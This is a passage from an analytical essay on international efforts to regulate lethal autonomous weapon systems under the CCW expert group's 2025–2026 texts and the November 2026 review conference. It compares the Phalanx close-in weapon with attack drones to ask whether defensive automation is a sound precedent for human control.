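*Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the convention's group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems, sets out the four limits most clearly. It advises states to restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. A November 2024 version already treated human control and judgement as essential, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

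Two other measures in the December draft help keep the limits in force. First, the weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, including by learning during use. Second, people should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should disable itself. Phalanx's fixed rules fit the first measure well. A drone that has lost contact could meet the second only by switching itself off or destroying itself.

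The draft says states "should" take these measures, which is weaker than "must". Its ban on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit is firmer.

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists four later versions of the text, the last of which is the final report that the group adopted overnight on 4–5 September 2026. In August, the ICRC complained that the restriction to objects military by nature had been removed. On 3 September, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph that had attracted strong disagreement, according to a machine-made transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The Austrian delegate regretted the removal and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

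Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the draft report's paragraph on human control, which called for a responsible chain of command so that a human could assess whether an attack was legal. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final report still affirms that the law requires human control and judgement, but that the group negotiating the report cut references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* also reports that the United States wanted flexibility on human judgement.

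These cuts matter for the four limits because a commander must predict what the weapon will do to choose a sensible area and duration. Without a traceable record, investigators may not be able to tell whether the weapon stayed within its limits.

### Would the text cover Phalanx?

Phalanx in automatic mode would probably count as a lethal autonomous weapon system under the December draft, which describes such a system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator sets the parameters of its targets, so adjusting Phalanx's speed limits would not exclude it. A weapon used only to destroy objects also counts.

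According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, the chair said just before the group adopted the report that he understood the final description to depend on what a system can do. He also said the group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but not adopted them. A defensive purpose would therefore not exclude Phalanx from the description. US policy, by contrast, defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what its users intend it to do.

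The chair also distinguished a "specific group of targets" from a class of targets. Personnel choose a specific group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. With a class, the system decides which objects to attack, so a weapon that attacks a class still falls within the description. The chair's idea of a specific group closely resembles the American idea of a specific target group, and it leaves the same difficulty when a formation of tanks scatters before the drones arrive.

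The chair's explanation isn't part of the text, and states may read it differently. Both the December draft and the final report also allow for future changes to the description, and the December draft expressly mentions that certain types of systems could be excluded. Countries that own close-in weapons could ask for such an exclusion.

### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's review conference, held every few years, met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters, around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The proposal failed because the convention decides by consensus.

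The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had used a UN General Assembly committee the month before to call for negotiations.

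Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts' task has moved from listing possible elements to writing an instrument, but any country can still block a binding one. Al Bayan reports that some observers want to consider negotiating outside the convention if the consensus rule keeps preventing a treaty. Such a treaty could be stricter, but it wouldn't bind countries that refused to join, which might include most of the largest developers of these weapons.

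Until states agree on new rules, the existing law of distinction and precaution governs these weapons, and each state decides for itself which limits on targets satisfy that law.

### Are defensive weapons a sound precedent?

Navies have let Phalanx fire by itself for decades, so human control arguably doesn't require a person to approve each shot. If people control Phalanx well enough by choosing its mode, targets and time in use, they could control an attack drone the same way.

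Turkey's position in September fits this argument. Its delegate said that the report's references to control shouldn't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. She added that weapons may carry out functions autonomously, including self-protection, within limits that a human has authorised. Russia opposes any new restrictions. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

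Bode and Watts argue that decades of automated air defence have set too low a standard for human control, and that newer weapons shouldn't be held to the same one. Others could accept Phalanx but reject comparing it to attack weapons, which work under very different conditions.

| | Phalanx in automatic mode | Drones searching for tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Sign that the target is hostile | It is flying fast towards the ship | It looks like an enemy tank |
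| Area | A few kilometres around the ship | Possibly hundreds of square kilometres |
| Time for a person to decide | Seconds | Often minutes |
| Can a person stop it? | Yes, but perhaps too late | Only with a working radio link |
| Who is most at risk from an error | People in friendly and civil aircraft | Civilians, surrendering soldiers and friendly troops |

The difference in available time is the strongest reason not to treat Phalanx as a general precedent. Its crew lets the system decide each shot because a person may be too slow to save the ship. A commander whose drones take 20 minutes to arrive usually doesn't have that justification. The best counterargument is that the enemy may jam the radio link, forcing the drones to either decide by themselves or abandon the attack. Abandoning it is a military disadvantage, but in many attacks the commander could try again later, while a ship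 that fails to stop a missile may sink.

Still, "defensive" is a poor dividing line. Patriot and Aegis are defensive weapons, yet Patriot crews have shot down friendly aircraft and an Aegis crew shot down an airliner. Scharre thinks autonomous weapons could probably be lawful in some places without civilians, such as under the sea, if commanders limit strictly enough where and for how long they operate. An offensive weapon in deep, empty water might well be safer than Phalanx beside an airport.

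A better comparison would use the terms of the formula: how many harmless objects fit the description, how long the weapon is active, and how likely someone is to stop a mistake. If a proposed attack weapon matched Phalanx, as used in the open ocean, on all of these, it would be fair to treat the two similarly. The developers would have to show this with their own tests, because no navy has published Phalanx's error rate.
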